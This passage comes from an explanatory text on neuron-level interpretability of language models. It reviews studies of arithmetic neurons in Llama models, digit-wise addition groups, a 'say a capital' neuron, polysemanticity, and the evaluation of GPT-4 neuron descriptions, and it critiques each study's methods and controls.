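One can also disable a component that matters for the task and look for the neurons it affects, instead of starting with a sweep over neurons. Yu and Ananiadou (2024) did this with Llama-7B in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*. They set the parameters of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to zero in turn and tested it on 1,600 questions with two-digit numbers. Most heads made little difference, but removing head 22 of layer 17 reduced addition accuracy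 from 96.8% to 42.9%.

They then compared the hidden neurons with and without this head. A neuron's importance score is the rise in the answer's log probability when they add the neuron's output to the residual stream of its own layer and apply the model's final matrix immediately:

log p(answer | r + z_j c_j) − log p(answer | r),

where r is the stream before the MLP layer adds anything. The score requires no patched run, but like the logit lens it ignores later layers. The neurons whose scores fall most when the head is missing are the candidates. For "3+5=", the top three were these:

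| Neuron | Value with the head | Value without it | Tokens its column promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,696 of layer 28 | 6.21 | 0.95 | 8, eight, VIII, huit, acht |
| 7,164 of layer 25 | 8.44 | 2.08 | six, eight, Four, twelve |
| 5,769 of layer 19 | 3.79 | 1.28 | eight, VIII, 8, III |

The output columns are easy to interpret, but they show only which answer a neuron promotes, not whether it helps compute the sum. A neuron that promotes "8", "eight" and the French "huit" could also do so for "10 − 2", a question about how many legs a spider has, or a translation exercise. To learn whether the neuron has anything to do with addition, one would have to plot its activation on such prompts too.

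Yu and Ananiadou repeated the search for every addition and subtraction of one-digit numbers. Disabling the top 99 neurons for each question reduced accuracy by 100%, and disabling the top ten reduced it by 68.4%. When they kept the top 99 and disabled all other neurons in layers 17 to 31, accuracy fell by only 3.9%. They conclude that these neurons contain almost all the important information for predicting the answer.

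This overstates the result, because they chose the neurons separately for each question, based on the model's answer. Removing the neurons that promote "8" will make "8" less likely, and keeping them while removing neurons that promote other numbers will tend to make the model answer "8". As a control, they could keep the 99 neurons that most promote a wrong answer, such as "7". If the model then answers "7", the test doesn't show that the original 99 neurons did the calculation.

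The study also shows how to interpret neurons in early layers. At the token "3", neuron 4,072 of layer 12 appears to promote unrelated fragments such as "rd" and "quarters". But when its column is first multiplied by the attention weights of layer 15, which transform information on its way to later tokens, the top tokens include "III". A column that looks meaningless under the logit lens may therefore be interpretable once the weights of the component that uses it are applied.

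The dot product between one neuron's output column and a later neuron's input weights similarly shows whether the first tends to activate the second. For "3+5=", the layer 19 neuron's output column had large dot products with the input weights of the other two neurons in the table. When Yu and Ananiadou disabled the lowest neuron among the top 99 for each question, the values of the top neurons fell by 15.8%. So at least some of these neurons pass on a result that an earlier neuron had begun to promote.

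### Addition digit by digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose a more orderly account, in which separate groups of hidden neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of the result in parallel. They gave the models three-digit addition and subtraction problems without carries. For each digit position, they selected the neurons whose values best distinguished one single-digit calculation from another, such as 7 + 1 from 2 + 3 in the units.

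They then patched one group at a time. For example, the answer to "347 + 231 =" is 578, and giving the units group its values from "261 + 512 =" (773) should change the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, patching changed the answer as predicted in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70B version, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. Baeumel and colleagues report the best of seven selection thresholds in each case, which may exaggerate the effects somewhat.

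This prediction is specific enough to test a claim about function, because 573 is the answer to neither prompt. The separation between digits was incomplete, though. Patching the units group in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the predicted answer by 30.9 percentage points, but it also raised the probability of the answer with both the units and the tens of the second prompt by 10.6 points. The groups are also large. On average, 60.3% of a layer's neurons belonged to one of them, so the experiment can't show that any single neuron computes a digit.

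The researchers tested whether the units group encodes the carry by patching it from "347 + 415 =", where 7 + 5 carries a ten, into "347 + 231 =". If the group encoded the carry, the answer should become 582. The model favoured 572, so they suggest that separate mechanisms handle carries. But they had selected the groups using only prompts without carries. A neuron that activates only on a carry would have had the same value on all those prompts and could not have been selected, so the groups may leave out the carry neurons.

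To relate their account to the heuristics, Baeumel and colleagues charted the 20 most selective neurons per group in each of ten layers. Neuron 136 of layer 19, in the units group, responded to even results, and neuron 2,705 of layer 23, in the hundreds group, responded to results from 900 to 999. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristics like these are parts of a digit-by-digit calculation, but call the evidence preliminary.

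Single digits explain some heuristics better than others. A neuron that depends only on the tens digit should respond to results from 250 to 280 as strongly as to those from 150 to 180. The layer 24 neuron in the earlier study responded to only one range, so it must depend on the hundreds digit as well. Ranges that cross a hundred, such as 190 to 220, would be even harder to explain by single digits. Counting how many range neurons have responses that repeat every hundred would help decide between the two accounts, though both could be partly right.

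### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arithmetic is unusual in that a grid can cover all the relevant inputs. Arora and colleagues studied a less regular task, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has to work out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

For the Dallas question, they kept all hidden neurons whose attribution score was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. They excluded 12 neurons that appeared for every dataset and at many tokens. From the remaining 257, they hand-picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed particularly meaningful. They sorted these into six groups named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

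They then multiplied the values of each group by a number α between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's name. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state.

In the "say a capital" group, neuron 8,079 of layer 23 (L23/N8079) had the highest attribution score. The researchers scaled this neuron alone on all 50 questions, with α between 0 and 2. For most of them, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from Austin to Texas. Few experiments show so strongly that a single neuron can influence a large model, and the effect extended beyond the question they had used to pick the neuron.

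The experiment is less convincing as evidence that one neuron computes one step. If the neuron converted Texas to Austin, suppressing it would leave the model with Texas, as observed. But the same would happen if other neurons had already computed Austin and this one only promoted capitals over states. The group's name, "say a capital", suggests the second explanation. To help distinguish the two, a researcher could take the neuron's value from "What is the capital of the state containing Chicago?" and patch it into the Dallas question. If the neuron encodes a particular capital, the answer should move towards Springfield, but if it only promotes capitals in general, Austin should remain the top answer.

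Choosing the neurons by their descriptions makes the circuit look tidier than it is. The other 234 neurons also had high attribution scores, and we don't know what most of them contribute. A fair control would scale groups of the same size from these 234, to see how often they change the answer in ways that someone could explain afterwards. The choice of α matters too, because trying more values makes it more likely that one of them will produce an answer that fits the group's name.

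Scaling a neuron by α adds (α − 1) z_j c_j to the residual stream. At α = −4, a neuron with the value 2 takes the value −8, and the change is five times its normal contribution, in the opposite direction. The neuron may never take that value on real text. The single-neuron experiment has less of this problem, since α = 0 switches the neuron off and α = 2 only doubles it. Comparing the scaled values with the neuron's range over the 50 questions would show whether even a doubled value is unusual.

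The researchers also did not show that the neuron is specific to the task. Its automatic description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", which suggests that it is also active on "The capital of Texas is", where the model doesn't need to find the state. If the neuron matters just as much for that prompt, it is not specific to two-step questions. If scaling it also changes answers about the capitals of countries, it concerns capitals in general.

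### Neurons with several meanings

The group names describe what the neurons seem to do on one question, but many of these neurons do other things on other inputs. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one described as "words ending in 'un'". Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things.

In gated MLP layers, a hidden neuron's value can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and a negative value pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. Arora and colleagues therefore describe the two signs separately. Neuron 11,158 of layer 30, which ranked first at the last token in their agreement task, has large positive values on the English word "it" and large negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Charting only English sentences, or only positive values, would miss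 the neuron's response to the Russian words.

A polysemantic neuron can still perform an identifiable step in a particular task. Suppose a neuron activates on every carry in addition, and later layers use it as a carry signal, but it also activates on French verbs. The grid would show it matching carries perfectly, and patching on sums would confirm its function. But if carries occur at one token in 100,000 of ordinary text and French verbs at one in 1,000, only about 1% of its activations would be on carries. The neuron would have a clear function in addition without being specific to it, and ablating it to impair arithmetic would probably affect French as well.

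### Reading only the strongest activations

Researchers can't measure a neuron's value on every possible text, so they often look at the passages where it is highest and ask what they have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues warned in 2021 that this can mislead researchers studying BERT, because a neuron's top sentences may suggest one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different one in another.

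In 2023, Bills and colleagues automated the procedure by having GPT-4 write descriptions for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations on ten text samples, the five that activated it most and five chosen at random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, explain how a poor description can get a perfect score. Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to "2000" and "2001", but it responds only to "2000". The top five samples all contain "2000". If 1% of texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random samples does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, so about 95% of the time the test can't detect that half the description is wrong.

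Huang and colleagues therefore tested both directions of the claim. For 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, they generated sentences that fit the description and checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether these fit the description. On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the sentences that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the passages that activated them fit. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Higher scores were not associated with better results (the correlation was −0.1).

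These neurons were among the best-described 0.6% in the model, so descriptions of the others would probably do worse. However, the test counted any value above zero as an activation, so a weak response to an unrelated word counted as much as a strong response to a fitting one. The weak response may have a negligible effect on the residual stream. The descriptions still did much better than randomly assigned ones, which almost never matched.

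### Testing a description by patching

A neuron may respond reliably to years without affecting the model's output about them. To test for such an effect, Huang and colleagues looked for tasks whose answers depend on the described concept. If a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", then patching in its value from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001.

The same description can cover neurons with different functions, such as recognising a number and comparing two numbers. One study therefore used two tasks for each concept. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing the tense of a verb and naming a capital. For each concept, the study ranked neurons by the scores of matching GPT-4 descriptions, by how closely their activations followed the concept, and at random. It then patched increasingly large groups from each ranking. Groups chosen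 by description changed the answer about as often as random ones, except for neurons related to numbers, which did somewhat better. Groups chosen by activation did much better than either. In the first layer, patching the 20% of neurons that best followed the concept produced 80% of the effect of patching them all.

These results are a serious problem for anyone using the descriptions to choose which neurons to edit, but they are less conclusive about single neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching one neuron changed the model's answer, but they counted only complete changes, which single neurons rarely cause. The single neuron that often turned "Austin" into "Texas" was in a different model. The researchers found it with an attribution search and scaled it rather than patching it.

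The descriptions in the state-capital study came from a later method by Choi and colleagues (2024). It generates 20 descriptions for each neuron and keeps the one that best helps another model predict the neuron's activation values. This still judges a description by when the neuron activates, not by the neuron's effect on the model. Scaling the six groups added a causal test, but only for neurons that Arora and colleagues had already chosen because the descriptions were convincing.

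In the agreement study, the automatic descriptions did not capture what the neurons had in common. Neuron 12,056 of layer 19 has a large effect at the subject of the sentence, but its descriptions contain only the Portuguese word "podem" and references to objects or concepts, so someone searching them for "plural" would have overlooked it. When the researchers read the passages themselves, they found that the neuron takes negative values on plural subjects in English. Its positive values occur, less consistently, on plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

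Huang and colleagues doubt that ordinary language is precise enough to describe what a neuron computes. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. They suggest using a formal language, such as a programming language, so that it is always clear whether a description covers an input. The descriptions of arithmetic heuristics are already nearly this precise. "Result between 150 and 180" covers a definite set of prompts, so anyone can count how many of them activate the neuron and how many other prompts do, and test whether raising the neuron's value moves the answer into that range.
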